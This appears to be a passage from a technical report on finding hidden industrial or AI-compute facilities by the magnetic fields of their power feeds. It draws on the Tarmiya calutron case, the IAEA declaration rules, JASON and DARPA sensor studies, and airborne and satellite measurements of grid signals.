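During the war, imagery analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, so the buried line did not hide the site, though it may have hidden the site's purpose. An overhead line might have helped them, since analysts can estimate a line's capacity from its towers and conductors, and they could have asked why a missile factory needed 100 megawatts. But the agencies had already dismissed calutrons and might have explained the line some other way.

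The first real evidence of the plant's importance came by accident. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Large air raids followed against Tarmiya and a site with identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, in northern Iraq.

IAEA inspectors first reached Tarmiya on 20 May 1991 and ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. Iraqi officials told them that the plant made transformers, a clever story because it would explain all the electrical equipment. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the inspectors noticed that the huge electrical load and the many identical distribution cabinets did not fit this story. The IAEA report adds that a transformer factory needs machinery for shaping metal and winding coils, which building 33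 plainly lacked.

While the first team was in Iraq, a defector fled the country and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. New reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center, just after the inspectors left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron program studied the first team's pictures of Tarmiya. A second team went back on 24 June and recognized the site as a calutron plant. Four days later, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts, and on 7 July Iraq declared the program.

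The second team wrote that the unusual power and cooling equipment in buildings 33 and 245 had led it to its conclusion, but this probably overstates the equipment's role. The first team had seen the same cabinets and transformers without having the defector's account, and left without working out what the plant did. The power equipment was enough to discredit the cover story, but inspectors needed other information to identify the plant's real purpose. The buried feed seems to have played no part in finding the site. Inspectors learned of it after they had begun investigating the plant, and there is no report of anyone tracing it from the grid.

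The inspectors reasoned the same way about smaller sites, where they could compare a building with its power supply only because they were inside it. At Tuwaitha, building 80 had a 7.4-megawatt supply, far too much for its size and declared purpose. Nearby, at Al Hamath, two halls shared more than a megawatt and a substantial water-cooling system. An Iraqi officer said the halls were for truck maintenance, and officials later called them a machine shop. The inspectors believed neither story and concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

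### What a magnetic survey might have detected

Nobody has reported a magnetic survey of Tarmiya, so the figures here are calculations. Delivering 100 megawatts at 30 kilovolts would require about 1,900 amperes in each phase, nearly nine times the current in the 50-megawatt example at 132 kilovolts. The full 175 megawatts would require about 3,400 amperes.

A single set of cables could hardly carry so much. The large 132-kilovolt cable that del-Pino-López and colleagues tested is rated at 732 amperes, and even 100 megawatts would need three circuits with conductors of that size. If all the circuits had the same phase order, their fields far from the cables would add up as if one circuit carried all the current. Other arrangements would cancel part of the field. The table is for circuits with the same phase order and the earlier spacings of 0.3 meters for flat formation and 0.1 meters for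 trefoil.

| Load | Current per phase | Layout | 20 m | 100 m | 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 1,900 A | flat | 500 nT | 20 nT | 200 pT |
| 100 MW | 1,900 A | trefoil | 120 nT | 5 nT | 47 pT |
| 11 MW | 220 A | flat | 57 nT | 2.3 nT | 23 pT |
| 11 MW | 220 A | trefoil | 13 nT | 0.5 nT | 5 pT |

At 1 kilometer, one ampere of net current would produce as strong a field as the flat circuit's balanced currents at 100 megawatts. At full load, the plant's feed would have produced an unusually strong magnetic field because Iraq supplied it at such a low voltage. A good magnetometer passing within a few hundred meters could easily have detected it.

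Distinguishing the Tarmiya feed from other power lines would have been harder. The overhead line in the earlier example carries only 50 megawatts, but it produces a field of about 300 picotesla at 1 kilometer, stronger than the Tarmiya feed's field at 100 megawatts. The major substation at the far end of the feed presumably had several such overhead lines. A searcher would have had to notice a buried circuit that was missing from the map, probably while flying over a military exclusion zone.

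The lower rows of the table are closer to what a survey would have measured. Building 33 had room for 70 separators, and Iraq began installing them in January 1990 at about one a month. Eight were working when the war began. If power use rose in proportion to the number working, the plant was drawing about 11 megawatts, or 220 amperes per phase. Before 1990 the feed could have carried little more than the power for construction and lighting, so a magnetic survey in 1989 would probably have missed the plant, even though photographs would have shown its buildings.

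Ash Sharqat is a clearer example of this problem. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, reports in *Nuclear* that Iraq decided on this second plant in late 1987, either to replace Tarmiya if it was put out of action or to add to its output. Iraq planned to install separators there only after it had finished installing them at Tarmiya, so the feed was almost idle and a magnetometer would have had very little to detect. Iraq had reused the plans from which a Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya, and bombers hit Ash Sharqat because the two sites looked alike. A cavern that is ready for its chips but still empty would be just as hard to find by its current, though the excavation might already have revealed it.

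### Missing power lines at Hasaka

After Tarmiya, an analyst who sees a large industrial building with no power lines has some reason to suspect a buried feed. That happened in 2011 with a factory near Hasaka in northeastern Syria. Jeffrey Lewis, publisher of the blog Arms Control Wonk, wrote in *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011) that the IAEA was said to be interested in the site. The factory's website showed halls full of textile machines, but some people believed that Syria had originally meant the building for centrifuges, apparently because it resembled a plant planned for Libya with the help of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who sold centrifuge technology abroad.

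One of the blog's regular commenters pointed out that the site had no high-voltage lines, which either a textile mill or a centrifuge plant would need. In *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), Lewis wondered whether the lines were underground, which he thought would be "an excellent sign of concealment and deception". But since both kinds of plant need the lines, their absence does not make a centrifuge plant more likely, unless Syria would have buried the lines to a centrifuge plant but not those to a mill.

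The factory turned out to be an ordinary textile mill. In *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), the German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger describes how he telephoned makers of textile machinery until he reached Jürgen Grobe, the East German engineer who had supervised the project from 1981 to 1984. Grobe described the layout before seeing a satellite picture and remembered installing more than 75,000 spindles. Lewis then found a Landsat image from May 1984 showing the building already in place. Construction had begun well before January 1984, when Khan made his first documented approach to a foreign customer. The published account does not describe how the mill got its electricity.

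A magnetic survey could have shown whether Hasaka had a buried feed and roughly how much load it carried. It would not have shown whether the plant was meant for centrifuges, because a spinning mill with 75,000 spindles would also be expected to draw a steady industrial load. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, had suggested measuring the thickness of the concrete floor, which might have shown whether the builders expected centrifuges. That measurement, like counting the transformers at Tarmiya, would have required going inside.

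### Declaring every site above 10 megawatts

After the discoveries at Tarmiya, the IAEA made electricity supply part of its long-term monitoring of Iraq. Its *Plan de contrôle et de vérification continus du respect par l'Iraq* (1991) required Iraq to list, within 30 days, every installation and site with an electricity supply of more than 10 megawatts, whether or not it was nuclear-related. Applied to AI, the same threshold would cover a cluster of about 6,000 H100s with cooling, which is smaller than the hidden sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten.

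Iraq refused and would identify only two such sites, both belonging to its atomic energy commission, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Director General* (1992). The refusal is not evidence of more hidden plants, since Iraq was resisting much of the monitoring plan at the time, and any government at odds with its inspectors might hesitate to give them a map of its largest electrical loads.

A complete list would make magnetic evidence more useful. At Hasaka, a measured current could not have shown whether the building was a mill or a centrifuge plant. Under a rule like the IAEA's, an inspector would not have to determine that from outside, because a feed carrying 40 megawatts to an undeclared site would be a violation whatever the building contained. The inspector would still need to find the feed among the declared ones and show that it carried more power than the threshold, which requires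 knowing its voltage.

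## The airborne power-line sensor described to JASON

An aircraft with a sensitive enough magnetometer might find a buried feed without any list of declared sites. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, looked into this in the late 1990s, after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked it for new ways to study underground facilities. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) describes a briefing on an airborne sensor for mapping large power grids. The sensor measured the magnetic field along three axes, with a noise floor of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ tesla (0.05 picotesla) per root hertz, 1/200 of the floor of the magnetometer in the earlier examples. From an altitude of 100 meters, it had a ground resolution of 5 meters. It could detect power lines up to 40 kilometers away and lines buried up to 100 meters deep.

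Happer and colleagues repeat these figures without naming the sensor's maker or describing a test. They say the sensor detects unbalanced currents, which are the net currents in the earlier calculations, so anyone can check whether the figures are plausible.

### From the feeder network to the substation

JASON's proposal is for studying a facility whose location is already known. An unmanned aircraft or a land vehicle would carry the magnetometer around the area to map the power lines, mainly to identify the substations that supply the facility. Small hidden sensors on or near the lines would then monitor the current for signs of activity and for distortions that reveal the type of equipment inside. The interest was partly military, because power lines are also potential targets.

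This is a way to confirm a suspected site rather than search for an unknown one. However, Happer and colleagues note in parentheses in their recommendations that mapping feeder networks would also help to detect facilities, but they do not explain how. Presumably an analyst would compare the map with the known customers and look for a heavily loaded line that serves none of them.

The report's scorecard of ten methods rates power-line monitoring and four others "promising", but rates detecting machinery by its own magnetic field only "uncertain". It lists a standoff distance of about 100 meters for power lines, which seems to contradict the 40-kilometer range.

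The two numbers are for different tasks. The 40 kilometers is the range for detecting that a power line exists. The scorecard rates how well each method can characterize a facility, which for power lines means measuring the current and voltage of its machinery, and that requires a sensor on or close to the line. JASON's conclusions support this reading. They list power-line sensing among the methods to use near a facility, and not among those that work from a distance, which JASON defines as more than 1 kilometer.

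Happer and colleagues suggest two ways to monitor a line from 100 kilometers or more if nobody can place a sensor nearby. A receiver could pick up radio noise from electrical discharge around the conductors, or a radar could detect vibrations in the cables and towers, which the current may cause to move by up to a millimeter. They concede that both ideas would take considerable work to prove. Neither would help with a buried cable, which has no discharge into the open air and no moving parts that a radar could reach.

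### Testing the 40-kilometer range

One ampere in an endless straight wire produces a field of 5 picotesla at 40 kilometers, a hundred times the sensor's noise in a one-second measurement. Several generous assumptions behind this figure make the claim look easy to meet. The table shows the effect of dropping them one at a time for the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, using the earlier formulas. The last column gives the measuring time needed for the signal to reach five times the sensor's noise.

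| Source of the field | Field at 40 km | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|
| Net current of 1 A, endless wire, no return current | 5 pT | under 1 second |
| Net current of 1 A, very long cable in hard rock | 0.4 pT | under 1 second |
| Net current of 1 A, very long cable in moist soil | 0.13 pT | 4 seconds |
| Net current of 1 A, 5 km cable in moist soil | 0.016 pT | 4 minutes |
| Balanced currents of 219 A, flat | 0.014 pT | 5 minutes |
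| Balanced currents of 219 A, trefoil | 0.003 pT | 1.5 hours |

The return current in the soil weakens the field by a factor of 40 in moist ground, and the short length of a real feed weakens it by another factor of 8. If there is no net current, only the balanced field remains. With the cables in trefoil, that field is about 1,500 times weaker than the original 5 picotesla, or about 370 times weaker if the feed runs at 33 kilovolts and carries four times the current. An aircraft could not make the measurement in the last row, because at 200 kilometers per hour it would travel 300 kilometers in the time needed.

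The claim is much more believable for the lines the briefing was about. A large overhead line carrying 1,000 amperes, with its conductors 10 meters apart, produces about 2 picotesla at 40 kilometers from its balanced currents alone. The sensor could detect that in well under a second. A 40-kilometer range is therefore physically plausible for the main lines of a national grid, but it does not apply to a short buried cable.

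Natural noise shortens the range further. Happer and colleagues point out that magnetic disturbances from lightning and the upper atmosphere limit detection more than instruments do. Near 50 hertz this background is usually a few tenths of a picotesla per root hertz, several times the sensor's own noise. They suggest measuring only the vertical part of the field, because the natural disturbances are mostly horizontal. That may help close to a cable, but at 40 kilometers the cable's field is also nearly horizontal because of the return current in the ground.

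With background noise of 0.3 picotesla per root hertz and ten seconds of measurement, the sensor could detect one ampere of net current on a very long cable at about 20 kilometers in moist soil. The range is about 13 kilometers for a 5-kilometer feed and a little over 3 kilometers for a trefoil feed with no net current. These ranges do not account for clutter from ordinary power lines.

The depth claim is easier to accept. A cable 100 meters below ground is 200 meters from an aircraft flying directly above it at 100 meters. At that distance, one ampere of net current would produce almost 1 nanotesla, and the balanced trefoil currents would produce more than 100 picotesla. Both fields are thousands of times the sensor's noise in a one-second measurement.

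### Flight height and resolution

A resolution of 5 meters is reasonable for locating a single cable, but it cannot mean that the sensor separates two cables 5 meters apart. From 100 meters up, the balanced field of a cable stays above half its peak strength over a strip about 200 meters wide, and the field of its net current does so over a strip about 350 meters wide. Two cables within such a strip look much like one. For a single cable, the signal is strong enough for software to locate the center of the strip to within a small fraction of its width. An aircraft at 200 kilometers per hour covers 5 meters in a tenth of a second, only about five cycles of the current.

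The strip widens in proportion to height. From 1 kilometer up, the 50-megawatt feed would still produce about 5 picotesla from its balanced trefoil currents and about 100 picotesla from one ampere of net current, so the sensor could easily detect it. But the strip would be at least 2 kilometers wide, and in a populated area it would include many other lines. Flying low therefore helps more with separating a feed from nearby lines than with detecting it.

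### Motion noise

The noise floor in the briefing is hard to achieve in flight. A three-axis sensor measures the field along each of its axes, so rotating it changes how much of the Earth's field each axis picks up. The Earth's field is so strong that a rotation of one billionth of a radian can change a reading by 0.05 picotesla, which equals the sensor's noise in one second. Slow rotation does little harm, but engines, propellers and rotors shake an airframe at frequencies around 50 hertz, where the vibration resembles a power-line signal. To detect one ampere at 40 kilometers over moist soil, the sensor could rock at 50 hertz by no more than two or three billionths of a radian.

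A total-field magnetometer, which measures only the strength of the field, avoids most of this problem. But it registers only the part of the cable's field that points along the Earth's, and it doesn't measure direction. Direction is useful because a long cable has no field along its own length, so readings on three axes can show which way it runs.

DARPA's Counter-Underground Facilities program aimed to locate a facility's critical systems, including its power supply, according to the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005). In *Counter Underground Facilities*, a 2004 talk, Duckworth said that the surroundings limited the program's best ground sensors more than the sensors' own noise did. DARPA now wanted a Low-Altitude Airborne Sensor System that could search wide areas quickly. Aviation Week's *DARPA seeking sensors to detect hidden facilities* describes it as a package for detecting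 power infrastructure and underground or hidden facilities. Duckworth said the first challenge was removing the noise made by the airframe and propulsion.

DARPA planned to tow a quiet pod carrying three-axis and total-field magnetometers below a crewed aircraft. The aircraft would fly over underground facilities in the mountains and over a town whose power supply DARPA could control. These flights would have come close to testing JASON's idea directly, but their results do not seem to be public.

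DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), published eleven years after JASON's report, still lists electromagnetic sensing among the program's methods, but nearly all the work it describes concerns gravity sensors for finding tunnels. The magnetic work may have failed, or it may have become secret, since the same budget has a separate line for classified sensors. A sister program transmitted electromagnetic waves into the ground and measured the response from a pod under a helicopter. It reported that the noise floor of its sensors had limited its performance, so low-noise sensing from the air was still a problem for DARPA.

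### What survey aircraft record

Geologists have flown power-line receivers for decades. The US Geological Survey (USGS) credits one of its geophysicists with overseeing construction of the first airborne receiver, which others then used to map the resistivity of the ground. The method works because the ground changes a power line's field, and the same effect would cause errors in estimates of the current in a hidden feed.

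Survey aircraft now routinely carry this kind of receiver. Sander Geophysics' *Frequency Domain EM* lists a 50/60-hertz power-line monitor among the equipment on one of the company's planes. *The JAC Airborne EM system* describes one in the nose cone of an aircraft flown by a Finnish-British partnership. Operators use the monitor to see where power lines have spoiled the main measurements, so they have little reason to find out how far away it can detect a line.

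*Effects of Infrastructure on Geophysical Exploration* (Hine and Bishop, 2021) reproduces a map from the power-line monitor of a groundwater survey in Denmark. The main transmission network is clearly visible on it, although the survey was not designed to find power lines. Ordinary commercial equipment can therefore map a grid from the air, which is the first step in JASON's plan. Picking out one buried feed is harder, and the Danish map is not evidence that the monitor could do it.

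Hine and Bishop also report how close to a power line other measurements become useless. The distance ranges from 150 meters to 1 kilometer for airborne electromagnetic surveys, and is up to 400 meters for buried cables between wind turbines. The survey aircraft transmits a pulsed field that drives currents in any long earthed conductor below, so the interference often appears even when the line is switched off. These distances are therefore mostly not detection ranges for the current in the line.

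Kang, Dewar and Knight (2021), in *The effect of power lines on time-domain airborne electromagnetic data*, predicted that this interference would reach 174 meters from a line. In their field data it reached only about 105 meters on average, 60 percent of the prediction. They attribute the shortfall to corroded or otherwise degraded earth electrodes at the foot of the poles, which would weaken the current that the transmitter drives around the loop.

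A ground survey in Tasmania, made before the Hellyer ore deposit was discovered, is a better guide to the field of the load current. The crew could not collect reliable data within about 200 meters of a live line because its 50-hertz signal overwhelmed their equipment, which was built to ignore it. An instrument designed to detect that signal should work from much farther away.

A searcher could use the interference from a survey's own transmitter, because it does not depend on how much power the cable is carrying. An aircraft with a transmitter might have detected even the nearly idle feeds at Tarmiya before 1990 and at Ash Sharqat, if the cable sheaths were earthed at both ends and the aircraft passed within a few hundred meters. The transmitter also drives currents in pipelines, railways and wire fences, so a searcher would have many false alarms to check. Hine and Bishop show a pipeline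 in Australia with a response much like that of an orebody.

Ordinary magnetic surveys, which measure the steady field, are of little use here. The Australian surveys that Hine and Bishop reproduce show large transmission lines, probably in large part because of their steel towers, which a buried feed lacks. The surveys do not show local distribution lines.

### Drones with magnetometers

A drone can fly lower than a crewed aircraft, but its motors are close to the sensor. Efrem, Coutu and Saeedi (2024), in *Suspended Magnetometer Survey for Mineral Data Acquisition with Vertical Take-off and Landing*, strapped a fixed-wing drone to a frame on the ground, ran its motor at different power levels and moved a magnetometer around it. They could detect the motor at full throttle from up to about 9 meters away, so they hung the magnetometer on a 10-meter tether. They then surveyed an area of 500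 by 700 meters in Ontario from a height of 85 meters. The results had a correlation of about 98 percent with those from a crewed plane.

That survey measured variations in the steady field of tens of nanotesla or more, which is much easier than detecting picotesla at 50 hertz. If the motor's noise falls with the cube of distance, detecting a signal a thousand times weaker would require ten times the separation, or a 100-meter tether, which is impractical on a small drone. The ground test did not examine how much of the noise is near 50 or 60 hertz, which would matter a great deal. The sensor also swings on its tether, which puts readings a few meters from where they should be. That error would account for most of a 5-meter error budget, although the motion itself is easy to tell apart from the grid's signal because a 10-meter pendulum takes about six seconds per swing.

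Other drones have measured alternating fields directly. Vasiljević, Martinović and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of two-wire power line UAV localization based on the magnetic field*, fixed four cheap magnetometers to a drone and flew it indoors around two parallel wires, each carrying 31 amperes at 50 hertz. Software extracted the 50-hertz part of each reading and calculated the drone's position relative to the wires, with errors similar to those of precise satellite positioning. The fields were probably a few microtesla, more than a thousand times stronger than the field 100 meters above a 50-megawatt feed. The calculation also used the wires' current and spacing, which a searcher would not know. A nearby cable with a small current can produce the same reading as a more distant cable with a large one, but readings from several positions can distinguish them because the nearer cable's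 field changes faster as the drone moves.

The US Army has developed a drone sensor that detects power lines from their electric and magnetic fields so that the drone can avoid them or fly alongside. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers develop breakthrough sensors for small drones* quotes the sensor's inventor, David Hull, as saying that lines produce large fields that cheap, low-power sensors can easily detect. Combining measurements of the two fields also shows which way the power is flowing, and New Atlas, a technology news site, suggests that the sensor could map grids from the air. Following the flow of power would be a good way to trace a line from a substation to a hidden customer. This works only on overhead lines, since a buried cable's electric field does not reach the surface.

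### The flying needed to cover 10,000 square kilometers

The time a search takes depends mainly on the spacing between flight lines. Hine and Bishop say that helicopter surveys, which look for small conductors in the ground, usually space their lines 100 to 200 meters apart. A search for live power feeds could use much wider spacing. With lines 1 kilometer apart, the aircraft comes within about 500 meters of every cable. At that distance, one ampere of net current produces 400 picotesla, and the balanced currents of the 50-megawatt trefoil feed produce 21 picotesla.

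Covering a 100-by-100-kilometer square would take 50,000 kilometers of flying with lines 200 meters apart, or 10,000 kilometers with lines 1 kilometer apart. The table uses the speeds and flight times that Efrem and colleagues give for four kinds of aircraft. It leaves out turns and the trips to and from base.

| Aircraft | Speed | 200 m spacing | 1 km spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine plane | 200 km/h | 250 hours, 42 flights | 50 hours, 9 flights |
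| Helicopter | 103 km/h | 490 hours, 162 flights | 97 hours, 33 flights |
| Fixed-wing drone | 80 km/h | 625 hours, 209 flights | 125 hours, 42 flights |
| Small multirotor drone | 40 km/h | 1,250 hours, 2,500 flights | 250 hours, 500 flights |

The wider search would cost about $50,000 and the closer one $250,000 at the $5 per kilometer that Efrem and colleagues give for the plane. Real operations are slower than the table implies. The aircraft described in *The JAC Airborne EM system* flew about 85,000 kilometers in almost 700 hours in 2006, averaging just over 120 kilometers per hour. At that speed, 10,000 kilometers would take about 80 hours in the air, or six weeks of flying at the partnership's 2006 pace.

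These are modest sums for a government, and searching a suspicious region at 1-kilometer spacing is practical. Searching a country the size of Iraq, about 440,000 square kilometers, at the same spacing would take about five years at the partnership's 2006 rate, though a government could shorten this by hiring more planes. If a sensor could reliably identify a feed at 40 kilometers, a plane could search the 100-kilometer square in about an hour with two passes.

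Terrain and buildings would also interfere. EM GeoSci, an online textbook, says that helicopters usually tow their sensors at least 20 or 30 meters above the ground and that fixed-wing systems fly at about 100 meters, though both may have to climb over mountains and tall trees. Wind farms are harder to survey. Hine and Bishop suggest keeping 150 to 200 meters from the blades, which leaves room for only one or two low passes between turbines 600 meters apart. The ground below is also full of buried cables, so a wind farm would be a good place to hide another cable.

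### Access to the airspace

All of these estimates assume that the aircraft is free to fly anywhere. Happer and colleagues conclude that most of the methods they studied work only at short range and are therefore unlikely to be useful in countries that deny or restrict overflights. For this reason, they emphasize small sensors that an aircraft could secretly drop near a facility, probably at night, though they warn that the host country might still detect the flight.

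Flying the sensor along the border would reveal little. Based on the ranges calculated above, which ignore clutter, it could detect a 5-kilometer feed with one ampere of net current up to 13 kilometers inland, and a builder can choose a site farther inside the country. Flying above air defenses does not help much either. At an altitude of 20 kilometers, the field from one ampere on a very long cable over moist soil is about half a picotesla, and the sensor cannot distinguish between lines within a strip about 40 kilometers wide.

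Inspectors would probably need to fly low over a country's territory, and an agreement could give them the right to do so. The government would then know when the plane was coming and could idle the chips until it had passed. With flight lines 1 kilometer apart, an aircraft comes within 2 kilometers of any given point on only about four passes, each lasting about a minute. Idling the chips would reduce the balanced currents in the feed, though not to zero, because the servers and cooling plant would still draw some power. It might reduce the net current much less, since the net current on the Dutch 150-kilovolt circuits stayed constant as the load changed.

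## The magnetic noise of the existing grid, on the ground and from orbit

The detection ranges calculated so far leave out clutter from the rest of the grid. Within a kilometer of a large transmission line, this clutter is thousands of times stronger than natural atmospheric noise. A searcher there has to get far closer to the feed than the sensor's noise floor suggests.

### Lightning and the ionosphere

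Most of the natural magnetic noise near 50 and 60 hertz comes from lightning. Its electromagnetic waves travel around the world in the gap between the ground and the ionosphere, a conducting layer of the atmosphere that begins about 80 kilometers up. The gap resonates at 7.8 hertz and several higher frequencies, known as the Schumann resonances.

Gravitational-wave observatories have measured this noise because it can produce a false signal in two distant detectors at once. *Correlated magnetic noise in global networks of gravitational-wave interferometers* (2013) reports a field of 0.5 to 1.0 picotesla per root hertz for the resonances. *Correlated 1-1000 Hz magnetic field fluctuations from lightning over earth-scale distances* (Janssens, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar level at 7.8 hertz, measured with magnetometers at least a few hundred meters from any building. The noise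 is weaker at grid frequency, which is consistent with the 0.3 picotesla per root hertz assumed earlier for the airborne sensor.

A single lightning stroke is much stronger but very brief. Janssens and colleagues found that strokes changed the field by a few nanotesla for less than 10 milliseconds. One ampere of net current produces a field of about that strength at 100 meters. In one week of September 2019, they counted about 315,000 bursts that reached both American observatories, 3,000 kilometers apart, or roughly one every two seconds. Cutting out these bursts removed 7.5 percent of the recording but only part of the noise that the two sites shared.

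Natural noise is still manageable. Below 100 hertz, the waves lose at most about 11 percent of their strength over 1,000 kilometers, so a second magnetometer a few tens of kilometers away should measure nearly the same natural field, and software can subtract it. Clutter differs from place to place, so a distant reference sensor does little to remove it.

Instruments pick up the grid's signal even at sites that scientists chose because they were quiet. Janssens and colleagues found peaks at 60 hertz and its multiples, and filtered out the grid's signal before showing the waveform of a lightning stroke over the Caribbean. *Power line harmonic radiation observed by the Kannuslehto station* (Drastichova, Nemec and colleagues, 2025) describes grid harmonics detected continuously in northern Finland.

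### The fields of ordinary power lines

EMFs.info's *Overall summary* gives average fields for 43 British overhead lines at 275 and 400 kilovolts, calculated from a year of recorded loads. The average is 4 microtesla directly under a line, 136 nanotesla at 100 meters and 15 nanotesla at 300 meters. From 100 meters outward, the field falls almost exactly with the inverse square of distance. *Exposure to Magnetic Fields*, from EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, describes the same rate of decline for lines in the United States.

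If the law holds farther out, an average British line produces a field of about 1.4 nanotesla at 1 kilometer, about 4,500 times the natural noise in a one-second measurement. At that distance, the line's field is also about 250 times the balanced field of the 50-megawatt trefoil feed and seven times the field of one ampere of net current.

Small lines have weaker fields, but there are many more of them. According to EMFs.info, the typical field of a 400-volt line, the kind that serves a street, doesn't fall to 10 nanotesla until at least 20 meters away. The 50-megawatt trefoil feed produces 13 nanotesla at 20 meters, so a searcher walking through a suburb could easily confuse the two.

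### Magnetometers in Berkeley and Brooklyn

Dumont, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Do cities have a unique magnetic pulse?*, compared two cities using magnetometers with a noise floor of 70 picotesla per root hertz. One sensor recorded for four weeks in 2016 in a residential part of Berkeley, California, 90 meters from a commuter railway. Another recorded for four weeks in 2018 on the twelfth floor of an office building in Brooklyn, New York, 40 meters above a subway station.

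The reported variances imply that the field in Berkeley typically varied by about 100 nanotesla during the day and 10 at night. In Brooklyn it varied by more than 300 nanotesla at all hours. These figures include slow changes as well as fast ones, so they do not measure the noise at 60 hertz.

Berkeley's magnetic field is quieter at night because the trains stop from about 1:00 to 4:30 in the morning, but this would be of little use to someone looking for a power feed. Dumont and colleagues attribute the drop to signals below about 10 hertz, and the 60-hertz power signal and its harmonics are clearly visible in the data from both cities.

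*Sensitive magnetometry in challenging environments* (2020) suggests that magnetometers in cities could reveal clandestine activity through unusual magnetic patterns. But in the Berkeley measurements it reviews, the railway was the dominant source of noise. *Network of sensitive magnetometers for urban studies* (2017) describes the four synchronized sensors that made those measurements. Their readings differed between weekdays and weekends and with distance from the tracks. An analyst would need a long record of this ordinary variation before calling anything unusual.

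Dumont and colleagues also took pairs of portable sensors around Brooklyn. Two sensors seven meters apart on a sidewalk gave closely matching records, but the match quickly disappeared as the distance grew. They compared only changes slower than 10 hertz. Records from distant sensors might match better at grid frequency, since everything on the grid alternates at the same rate. Still, the nearest few sources probably dominate any reading in a dense city.

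### What satellites have detected

Satellites can pass over a country without its permission, and several have detected power grids. *Regarding the Theory of Power Lines Emission Propagation to the Space* explains that the ionosphere reflects most of the emission that reaches it but lets a few percent through to space.

Much of the evidence comes from DEMETER, a French satellite that collected data for six and a half years. Němec, Parrot and Santolík (2015) found in *Power line harmonic radiation observed by the DEMETER spacecraft at 50/60 Hz* that waves at the first few grid harmonics were much stronger above industrialized areas, even at an altitude of about 700 kilometers. The frequency matched that of the grid below.

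High harmonics reach orbit less often. *Power line harmonic radiation observed by satellite* reports 88 events in DEMETER's data, 45 from 50-hertz grids and 43 from 60-hertz grids. *Research of the Effect Caused by Terrestrial Power Sources* reports 133 events over China during the whole mission, with harmonics centered between 500 hertz and 4.5 kilohertz. In 129 of these, the satellite also detected the basic 50-hertz signal.

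A much smaller satellite can also detect the grid. Chibis-M, a 40-kilogram Russian microsatellite that flew from 2012 to 2014, carried an electric-field sensor with an effective length of only 42 centimeters. *Power line emission 50/60 Hz and Schumann resonances observed by microsatellite Chibis-M* (Dudkin, Pilipenko and colleagues) reports grid signals both by day and by night. *Electromagnetic pollution of near-Earth space by power line emission* (Pilipenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2021) collects results from this and other missions. The table combines them with a more recent measurement from the Chinese satellite CSES, described in *Electromagnetic emissions by ZEVS transmitter and the “Northern transit” power transmission line* (Savelyeva, Pilipenko and colleagues).

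| Satellite | Altitude | Source | Electric field |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMETER | 660–700 km | China's grid | about 0.6 µV/m |
| Chibis-M | 350–500 km | Brazilian power line | 0.6–1.0 µV/m |
| Chibis-M | 350–500 km | Japan's 60 Hz and 50 Hz grids | 0.36 and 0.32 µV/m |
| C/NOFS | 400–850 km | grids at low latitudes | 0.5–1.0 µV/m |
| CSES | about 500 km | Northern Transit line, Russia | 0.5–2.0 µV/m |

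In 2021 Pilipenko and colleagues wrote that no satellite had detected the magnetic part of these signals. The CSES satellite has since measured 0.5 to 1.5 picotesla above the Northern Transit line, on the Kola Peninsula in northwestern Russia.

### Why orbit is too far away to find one cable

The currents behind these signals are small. Pilipenko and colleagues calculate that 8 to 10 amperes of net current in a transmission line could produce 1 microvolt per meter in orbit at night, over ground with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-meters. Their model uses an infinitely long line, and a hidden feed may be only 5 kilometers long, so the result doesn't show that a slightly better sensor could detect the one ampere assumed for such a feed.

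The Russian transmitter ZEVS, on the Kola Peninsula, allows a rough check. It drives about 200 amperes through an antenna about 55 kilometers long, so its current times its length is 2,200 times that of a 5-kilometer feed with one ampere of net current. Savelyeva and colleagues report that ZEVS produced 2.5 microvolts per meter in orbit 800 kilometers away. Scaled down in proportion, the feed would produce about 0.001 microvolts per meter. The noise of the Chibis-M sensor was at best 0.04 microvolts per meter per root hertz, so it would have to average for over 20 minutes for the signal to equal the noise. In that time the satellite completes nearly a quarter of an orbit. The signal might be several times stronger closer to the site, but the satellite would stay close for only a minute or two.

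A better sensor would not be enough to pick out a feed, because the feed's signal would be mixed with those of every other line for hundreds of kilometers around. CSES could detect ZEVS up to 2,300 kilometers away, but ZEVS transmits at 82 hertz, where the grid produces no signal.

Spatial resolution from orbit is poor. DEMETER's harmonic events lasted a median of 12 seconds, during which the satellite traveled 90 kilometers. The mean distance was 156 kilometers. Even a circle 90 kilometers across covers more than 6,000 square kilometers. Chibis-M detected grid signals 500 to 800 kilometers from their apparent sources, and perhaps as far as 2,300 kilometers away.

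Pilipenko and colleagues calculate that, at DEMETER's altitude, the Earth's magnetic field shifts the strongest signal about 250 kilometers toward the equator from the line that produced it. *Conjugate observations of power line harmonic radiation onboard DEMETER* reports signals from China's grid as far away as the magnetically opposite point in the other hemisphere. Němec, Santolík and Hospodarsky, in *Power Line Harmonic Radiation Observed by the Van Allen Probes Spacecraft*, found evidence of waves bouncing between the hemispheres.

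Satellites can tell sources apart in special cases. Chibis-M recorded the change from 60 to 50 hertz as it crossed Japan, whose grid uses both frequencies. The CSES measurements are closer to what a searcher would need, because the pattern of the 50-hertz signal changed greatly as the satellite passed from one power line to another. But Savelyeva and colleagues already knew where those lines were, and a long transmission line is a far larger source than a short buried feed.

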